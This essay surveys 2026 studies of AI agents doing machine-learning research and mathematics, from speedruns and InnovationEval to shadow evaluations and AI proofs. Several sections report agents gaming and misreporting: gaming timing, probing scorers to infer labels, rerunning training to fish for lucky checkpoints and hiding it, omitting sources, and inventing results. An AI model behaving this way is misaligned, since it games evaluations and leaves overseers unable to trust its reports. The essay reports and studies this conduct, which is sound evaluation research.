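These gains are tiny compared with Fable 5's in Prime Intellect's study. The starting point probably accounts for some of the difference. METR's agents had to improve a program that contestants had been refining for almost two years, while Prime Intellect's began with one that people already knew how to improve a great deal. Prime Intellect also mentions NanoGPT-Bench, another test without internet access, in which agents worked for under three days and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. Agents seem to do best where many known techniques are still unused, as we would expect from Cunningham and Shetty's apple tree.

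### An idea from a different contest

In another speedrun, contestants train a network to recognise the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection with 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, without internet access. Opus and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. When they started from an older, slower program, they mostly shortened the training schedule and tuned settings.

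Fable cut the record to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images first. The full-size photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. Fable started with 24-by-24 versions, moved on to 28 by 28 and finished at full size. The smallest versions have 576 pixels instead of 1,024, so the early steps need much less computation. The network learns less from each step and needs a few more of them, but the whole run is still faster.

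This technique, progressive resizing, is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in a public record for this contest. By METR's standards, Fable imported it. Fable used it in four of its five attempts, so it wasn't a lucky guess.

The older models had also thought of this combination, but only Fable tested it. Opus listed progressive resizing as a possible improvement, then wrongly stated that a known solution already used it and never tried it. GPT-5.5 also considered the idea without testing it.

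Fable also gamed the timing more than the other models did. It moved preparation out of the timed part of the program, resubmitted its work to try to get a faster machine, and paused for a minute to let the chip cool. Its measured improvement was 22%, but only 7.6% remained after people removed the tricks.

### Searching with hundreds of tested ideas

Chenglei Si and his colleagues, who had found that AI research ideas scored worse after people carried them out, went on to build a system that tests such ideas automatically. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had a model propose 50 or 80 ideas at a time, write the code and run the experiments. In each later round, the model combined the strengths of ideas that had worked and also proposed completely different ones. These are the best results after ten rounds:

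| Task | Starting program | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a small model mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a speedrun model (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The choice of human comparison matters. On the mathematics task, the AI was compared with students in a Stanford course who had the task as an assignment. On the speedrun, it was compared with a community whose members had built on one another's work for a year and a half, and the AI's program took more than nine times as long as the community's.

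The starting program for the mathematics task used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that training worked better without two of GRPO's usual corrections. It got the best result by removing them, which left a simpler and older method, and then carefully tuning the settings. The best speedrun program combined several changes to the network with tuning and averaging the weights from different points in training.

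Most of the models' proposals were more ambitious than tuning. For example, over 90% of Claude Opus 4.5's proposals were changes to the algorithm. Some of the models' ideas closely resembled papers that had come out in the previous three months, although the models couldn't search for papers. Si and colleagues didn't try to assess how novel the ideas were.

They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to propose better ideas, with the experimental results as its reward. Its average idea improved, but its best idea didn't. Two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 proposals in a round at the start of training, and 119 by the end. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict this kind of narrowing mathematically. It is a particular problem in research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many safe ones.

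### Agents that beat human-tuned methods

The strongest result against human researchers comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety: how could people train AI systems that know more than they do? Researchers study this by letting a small, weak model play the part of the people. The weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

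(accuracy after training on weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

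The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could devise their own. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer without limit, so they could fit their methods to the test. One trick was to change a single answer and infer the correct label from whether the score rose. Another was to train from many random starting points and keep the run that scored highest by luck. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

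They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new data, from tasks about checking mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code.

People also supplied much of the variety in the agents' approaches. Without guidance, the agents soon converged on a few, such as having the model learn from its own answers. They improved faster and scored higher when the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. But giving them specific ideas in advance worked much worse, even though Claude had written those ideas.

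Wen and colleagues suggest that a group of agents might need diversity more than research taste, since an elegant method can do worse than a plain one in tests. This is plausible for their problem, where training a model took less than two hours, but less so where each test takes a lot of time or money.

### How one of the agents' methods works

One method that the agents developed scored 0.78 on the preference task. It estimates when to believe the weak model:

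1. Before any training, the strong model compares replies A and B several times, with different wordings and in both orders. Its average answer gives a first estimate of which reply is better, and the variation between answers shows how stable that opinion is.
2. A small statistical model estimates how often the weak model mislabels examples like this one. It takes into account how confident the weak model is, how strong and stable the strong model's opinion is, and whether the two agree.
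3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines the two estimates:

   P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better)

4. The strong model trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. Its new predictions replace its first opinion, and the process repeats.

Suppose the strong model's first estimate is a 70% chance that A is better, but the weak model chooses B. If the weak model is right 80% of the time on examples like this, the chance that A is better falls to

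(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the label becomes "probably B". If the weak model is right only 55% of the time on such examples, the same calculation gives 0.66, and the label stays "probably A".

Each part of this has a long history. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often individual doctors misjudge patients when nobody knows the right answers. Their method, like the agent's, alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the error rates. Machine learning researchers have often used similar methods to correct bad labels. The agent's contribution was to take the first estimate from the strong model itself and to use the stability of that model's answers in deciding how far to trust the weak one.

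If the primitives are published methods, this is recombination, and it would probably count as "adapted" in METR's terms. It is still the kind of work that many machine learning papers report, and it scored more than three times as high as the best method the researchers had tuned.

Wen and colleagues then tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's initial judgments were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect they asked for those judgments in the wrong way. The agents' ideas tended to depend on features of the models and data they were developed on, so a high score on a small problem did not reliably predict their value on a large one.

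### Unusual solutions that don't win

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that agents were more original than successful human competitors. They used ten past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. For each agent solution, they found the most similar programs among the hundreds or thousands that people had published for that contest, and GPT-5 rated the difference from 0 to 4.

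| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| People, bronze-medal level | 0.29 |
| People, silver-medal level | 0.52 |
| People, gold-medal level | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 agent | 1.42 |
| Agent solutions to a different contest | 2.39 |

As a check on the measure, the last row shows how different a sensible program looks when it solves the wrong problem. GPT-5's own solutions were well below that level, so they weren't just irrelevant.

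The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because people wrote the medal-level programs after the contest had ended, when they could read everyone else's work and had good reason to reuse it. A technique missing from one contest's programs can also be well known elsewhere, as progressive resizing was. Bhushan and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that agents rarely go beyond standard methods.

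More novel human solutions tended to win better medals, but only 21% of the GPT-5 agent's runs reached medal level. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 agent solutions that were very novel but scored badly. In 87% of them, the agent kept refining the same approach, typically without improvement. In a contest to identify diseases of cassava plants, the agent found a highly unusual approach within its first four attempts, then kept adjusting it and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

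## Research questions whose answers were withheld

Claude Fable 5 closed most of the gap in the speedrun without internet access, but it may have learned some of the contestants' ideas in training. Ordinary benchmarks can't rule this out because they measure how well a solution works, not where the idea came from. A withheld-answer test largely rules it out by giving an AI a research question that people have answered in work the AI hasn't seen. If the AI finds the answer, it has had an idea that was new to it. If it fails, we at least know that people were able to find the answer.

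Investigators can also identify the methods used in the human answer. If the answer only combines methods the AI already knows, being limited to recombining existing methods can't explain why the AI failed. The AI must have either overlooked the combination or failed to make it work.

In 2026 two groups ran tests like this on machine learning research. Epoch AI gave agents a score to improve. A group centred on Princeton University gave agents only a research question, and the people who had already answered it judged the results.

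### How Self-Distillation Policy Optimization works

Epoch AI compared its agents with a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The method addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Suppose a model writes a 40-line program with one wrong line. The program fails its test and the whole answer gets a low score, so training discourages the 39 good lines too. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance.

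SDPO gets more out of each attempt by having the model mark its own work:

1. The model answers a question, for example by writing a program.
2. It receives detailed feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then goes back through its original answer. For each token, it calculates how likely it would now be to write that token or any alternative. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the "self-teacher".
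4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with the feedback.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a later paper that builds on SDPO, gives the strength of the push on each token as

A = log [P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the program stops one step too early because the model wrote "<" instead of "≤". Without feedback, the model gave "<" a probability of 60% and "≤" 30%. After reading the error message, it gives them 10% and 85%. Then A is log(0.10/0.60), or about −1.8, for "<" and log(0.85/0.30), or about 1.0, for "≤", so training makes "<" less likely and "≤" more likely. On the correct lines, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, so A is close to zero and training has little effect on them.

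Training changes the model only in its role as student. *DemoPSD* (2026), another later paper, explains that the teacher might otherwise drift towards the student and start ignoring the feedback.

Most of SDPO's parts were already familiar. Researchers had long used distillation, including on the student's own attempts, but usually needed a stronger model as the teacher. In 2021, Anthropic researchers used a model with a helpful prompt as the teacher for the same model without the prompt. SDPO's main new step was to put feedback on the model's own mistakes in the prompt. If recombination means combining published methods, SDPO is mostly recombination, and an AI that could only recombine could still have found it.

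### The InnovationEval test

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, which is what one chip provides in about four months, and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. They didn't have to rediscover SDPO, since the test compares the size of the improvement:

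share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, an agent that reached 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the human gain.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from outside the task's scope. When Owen and Bye counted only the permitted part and compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't work, and Owen (2026), in a longer report with the same title, puts its share at about 2%.

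Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training and benefited from chance variation in the scores. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs of the same program will look about 1.5 points better than average. In parts of the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

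In their write-ups, the agents described their own mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any of these cases, an agent's account of its own originality is poor evidence, so finding out what it invented requires tracing the idea independently.

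### Models that already knew the answer

Before Owen and Bye had finished their write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Those models could no longer show whether AI could invent the method, but they could be used to test whether thinking of it was the only obstacle. If it was, models that knew the method should have matched its results.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the model scored lower than the paper reported.

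Part of the failure therefore lies in execution. An agent's chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(has the idea) × P(makes it work, given the idea)

If an agent has a good idea half the time but makes a good idea work only one time in ten, it succeeds 5% of the time. Having a good idea every time would raise that only to 10%. So we can't infer from the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 how often models have ideas as good as SDPO. Either agent could have thought of something similar, got a bad result from a faulty first version, and dropped it.

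Execution in this sense includes interpreting bad results as well as writing code. When Fable 5.1 got bad results, it had to decide whether the method was wrong for the task or its own implementation was at fault. It had strong reason to blame the implementation, because the method was known to work. A researcher with a new idea doesn't know whether it works, and so needs even better judgement about when to persist. The weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun had similar trouble, often rejecting useful changes after one bad run.

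Human researchers also struggle to reproduce papers, which often leave out important details. InnovationEval compares agents with one published success, SDPO. Most human projects produce nothing as good, so an agent could fail this test and still be as good as an ordinary researcher. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test with other methods.

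Agents do better when the missing piece is smaller. In December 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released FrontierCS 2, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. They took the code from 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and gave agents five hours to write a better replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

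Those agents had no internet access, but the papers were public, so some models may have memorized the answers. The remaining code also showed what kind of part was missing and where it belonged. Someone had already decided that this part was worth improving, which is much of what a researcher has to work out. Still, the result is strong evidence that agents can produce methods as good as published ones when they have a clear target.

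### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and one of that paper's authors reviewed the result as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

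They preferred this to ordinary peer review, which some AI-written papers have already passed. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An AI can also produce papers easily, so its developers can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten bad papers is accepted is 65%.

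One question was about personas, the traits a chatbot displays. Training a model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its weights in a particular direction. The agent had to find out whether such directions work like coordinates, letting developers measure and combine traits, and whether changing a trait this way affects behaviour that nobody trained.

The other question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables. Given the records of past patients and their diagnoses, such a model can predict the diagnoses of new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the model may become less accurate without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when accuracy dropped but ignore harmless changes in the data. The design also had to use some distinctive property of this family of models.

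Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for chips and full use of the internet, which was safe because the answers weren't on it. The original authors helped set the budgets and worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach. They gave the finished papers these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
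| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The personas paper scored highest on originality. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, thought the approach seemed new, although it mostly built on earlier work. He objected more to the choice of traits and data, and couldn't see what the agent's method made possible that existing methods didn't.

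The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then claimed that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead offered an alarm based only on the model's outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm was either the same as one published method or part of another.

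### How the research went wrong

The agents' early work was much better. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Most people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

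After more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs, the team identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what publishable research requires | Broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to problems | More caveats in reply to criticism of the experiments |
| Little backtracking | Six TabPFN approaches rejected within 14 hours, and no new one in the remaining days |
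| Poor awareness of resources | More than half of each model budget unspent |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers over the conference's page limit |

Several of these failures reinforced one another. The agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, dropped it when the result was poor, and then did the same with the next idea. This procedure will usually end with the least ambitious idea on the list, even if the first one was right. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

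The agents had plenty of warning from the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim instead of redesigning an experiment.

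Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI is better at judging research than doing it, developers could improve its research by using its judgements as a reward in reinforcement learning. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Developers would first need to show that the AI reviewers can recognise a good paper.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their results. They dropped claims that could easily have persuaded readers, and they reported negative findings. Subagents, the extra copies of the model that handled parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. These agents may have behaved differently because they had no score to exploit like the one in InnovationEval.

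The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It ended with a negative finding and no new method. Because Opus had spent too little and Sol too fast, a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped either.

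### Lack of creativity or early lock-in

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agents didn't recover from their failed ideas. The paper's wording favours a lack of creative problem-solving as the explanation. Some co-authors think the agents suffered from "epistemic lock-in", meaning they committed to early conclusions and couldn't use later evidence. Others blame faulty reasoning.

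The agents may have lacked creativity, since they knew what was wrong and still didn't think of a way round it. A better response might have been to reframe the question or find a stronger test of the same hypothesis. Africa reports that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, its next one was more limited and less exciting. If a lack of creativity is the explanation, the agents could produce ideas that the literature suggests but had little to add once those ran out. This would count against the view that recombination is enough, at least with these models.

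The argument for lock-in starts with the agents' first hypotheses, which were good. A model that can produce several ideas that impress an expert can presumably produce more. But after a hundred pages of notes on why an approach can't work, it will most likely write another page of the same. The agents could have given the question to a subagent that hadn't read those notes. They used subagents for other jobs but rarely to start again.

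Developers could probably fix lock-in more easily than a lack of creativity, which would need better models. For example, they could make agents start fresh every day or have several independent agents compare conclusions. The logs fit both explanations, because an agent that can't think of anything new and an agent that has stopped looking both keep polishing the same paper.

The TabPFN run counts against the van der Schaar Lab's claim that agents treat the definition of a task as settled, because the agent changed its task from building an alarm to arguing that nobody could build one. A good researcher might do the same after thorough experiments, and impossibility results are sometimes important, but this agent had very weak evidence. The instructions may also have encouraged the change, since they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

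### Limits of the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample, and their questions required the kind of new method that gets into a top conference. Much useful work in AI labs is less ambitious. The original researchers also spent months on their papers and used far more computation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and left much of their budget unused. That is a reasonable answer about money, but many capable people would also have failed, and the study didn't test human researchers who were new to the questions and had the same six days.

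The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own way of answering the question, both of which could have biased them. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, a comment he said he wouldn't put in a review. But bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers made similar criticisms. The team's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclosed this, recruited co-authors with other views and published the reviews.

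The result also depends on the software around the model. In the main experiments, a bug restarted the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring look like tasks for that software more than for the model. Many of the same failures appeared in the run with OpenAI's software, which partly answers this objection, but Kirgis and colleagues put less work into adapting that system.

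The study couldn't include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied to the copy that Epoch AI tested, its 2% score on InnovationEval may understate what the underlying model can do.

### Later tests with hidden criteria

Newer models have faced similar tests. In November 2026 Synthetic Sciences, a start-up, released FrontierML, a set of 25 machine learning research problems. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, each agent gets 12 hours, powerful chips and a library of papers and data. It can't see how the final result will be judged, so it has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. The problems include self-distillation (the family of methods that SDPO belongs to) and training a language model without backpropagation (the standard way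 to work out how to adjust a network's weights).

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the level that Synthetic Sciences counts as high performance on any problem. The average is hard to interpret because Radar Digital doesn't explain what scores of 0 and 1 mean. But the result suggests that the difficulties in the shadow evaluations persisted in the next generation of models.

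*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, in subjects from plasma physics to machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the ideas, along with conditions that a good study would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is strict, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, mostly because they claimed work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The scientists had already chosen the research direction, so poor choice of questions can't be the main explanation for these failures.

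A test from biology comes closer to separating knowledge from judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

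This fits Poincaré's view that selection is the hard part of invention. However, the criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment could have scored badly.

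## What AI mathematics shows

AI did much better on a mathematics test whose answers were withheld. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that for seven of the ten, at least one AI system gave a solution that expert referees thought needed at most minor revisions. The models were publicly available in May 2026, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars.

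By the autumn, AI systems were proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the claim that recombining existing methods keeps AI from major results. Either the systems did more than recombine, or recombination was enough to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Either way, the claim fails, at least for problems that people have already stated.

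### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each with a whole-number value from 1 to k. Each constraint links two variables. For example, it might require y to be 3 more than x, wrapping around to 1 after k. The constraints are called "unique" because each value of x allows only one value of y.

If some solution satisfies every constraint, we can find it easily by picking a variable, trying each of its k values and letting the constraints determine the rest. But suppose even the best solution breaks 1% of the constraints. If the broken ones are scattered at random, a chain of 100 constraints includes at least one of them about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and every value after it may be wrong.

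Khot conjectured that when k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. The percentages can be as close to 100 and 0 as we like. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that if the conjecture is true, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find.

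Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. They replace each value in the old problem with a long string of symbols and add constraints that each check a few places in the string. The rule for turning values into strings is called a code. A good code spreads the information so widely that an invalid string fails many checks. One standard choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value. With ten possible values, the string has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries.

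OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checkable version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, sent him that night. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it a "crazy recursive construction". The proof used neither the long code nor the better-known short code. She still suspected there might be a more natural proof.

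These were first impressions of a paper that Moshkovitz found impossible to read without AI help, and bad writing can make an idea look stranger than it is. But Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, also found no precedent for the construction. The construction adds a large set of hidden values behind the visible ones. Random noise in the hidden values rarely changes the result for a valid string but exposes a large class of invalid ones. The proof can therefore use, unchanged, an existing theorem known as KMS, after Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra.

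The AI therefore invented a code to fit a theorem that people had already proved. If published methods are the primitives, the code isn't a combination of them, although the proof combines the code with known results.

Minzer was pursuing a similar strategy. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), he had spent seven years on related questions. When he heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, he and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page paper, three weeks before the proof was released. They used a new code to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 conjecture. Human experts therefore also saw the need for a new code, but the AI found one that gave a stronger result.

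### Old theorems in new settings

The Unique Games proof was one of 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release. Xie examined 38 of the most prominent, looking for the main device in each proof and any precedent for it. Xie gives no totals because the labels overlap, but by a rough count, 16 of the main devices were new, nine were new combinations, 12 were a mixture and one was a small refinement.

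A device counted as new if Xie found no precedent for it, "even though its parts are classical". By that standard, the transformer would also be new. The labels are provisional because an AI did the initial reading and the searches for earlier work, and some searches were incomplete. None of the 38 proofs introduced a theory as far-reaching as motives or perfectoid spaces, which changed how mathematicians think about whole areas of geometry.

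Xie often found an established theorem applied to a subject where nobody had used it before. For instance, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether Thompson's group F, a collection of ways to stretch and shrink an interval, is "amenable", which roughly means that one can take fair averages over it. The proof that it isn't uses a 1983 theorem about a function f that moves every point of an infinite-dimensional ball by at least a fixed distance. The proof assigns each element of the group a point in the ball, calculated by applying f to an average of other elements' points. If the group were amenable, the averages before and after applying f would agree almost exactly, so f would hardly move some point in the ball. No such point exists, so the group isn't amenable.

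The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May also connected distant fields. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Physics World reports that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory, and that the number theorist Arul Shankar credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), so the hard part seems to have been making the connection.

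At least one AI system was explicitly designed to combine ideas. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) explains that several copies of an Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. The conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage on problems without special structure. A person defined the problem, the models found the proof and a computer checked it. This is good evidence that a system designed to recombine ideas can settle an important conjecture, although the models could also propose new ones.

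The recent searches for record-breaking elliptic curves were much less inventive. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. This one contains the point (3, 5), and the tangent there meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), whose coordinates are also fractions. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many points with fractional coordinates. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points, which is 1 for this curve. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

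The difference may come more from the problems than from the AI systems. Elkies's technique still had room for improvement, so there was little reason to abandon it when searching for a higher number. Experts had pushed known approaches to the Unique Games Conjecture for more than two decades, and a slightly better version of one would probably not have counted as progress. If so, the tuning and stacking that agents do in speedruns reflects both what such contests reward and what the agents can do.

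### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate is off by about 38,000.

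Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, but nobody has read all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

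Until more people understand the proof, nobody can say how much of it is new. Alpöge sees it as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and these repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from an easier problem when Claude suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of known operations called theta lifts. Studying the primes up to X would take about √X theta lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

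He says a known operation was used in a startling way. He is well placed to judge, but he works for the company that made Claude and says he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics. As Zador noted, mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that a problem about the primes had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's earlier result on it, from August, seemed to supply one.

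People are working hard to understand the proof. Mathematicians have published guides of 73 and 265 pages, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, making it roughly 58 times shorter, so a count of the new ideas in the original would have included a great deal that the theorem didn't need.

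Other AI proofs have changed in a similar way. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any number of arrows, each no longer than 1, we can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum is within a fixed distance of zero. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that much of the advanced mathematics in one early proof was unnecessary unless you needed the smallest possible distance. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof.

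A similar case is the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had based many other results on it. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites refutations by OpenAI and by Claude from October 2026, and an "elementary refutation" by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass from November.

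A short proof could show that an AI's idea was a small variation on a known one, or it could make clear a new idea that was hard to see in the first version. We can't tell which from the proof's length alone, because many great ideas look simple once someone has explained them.

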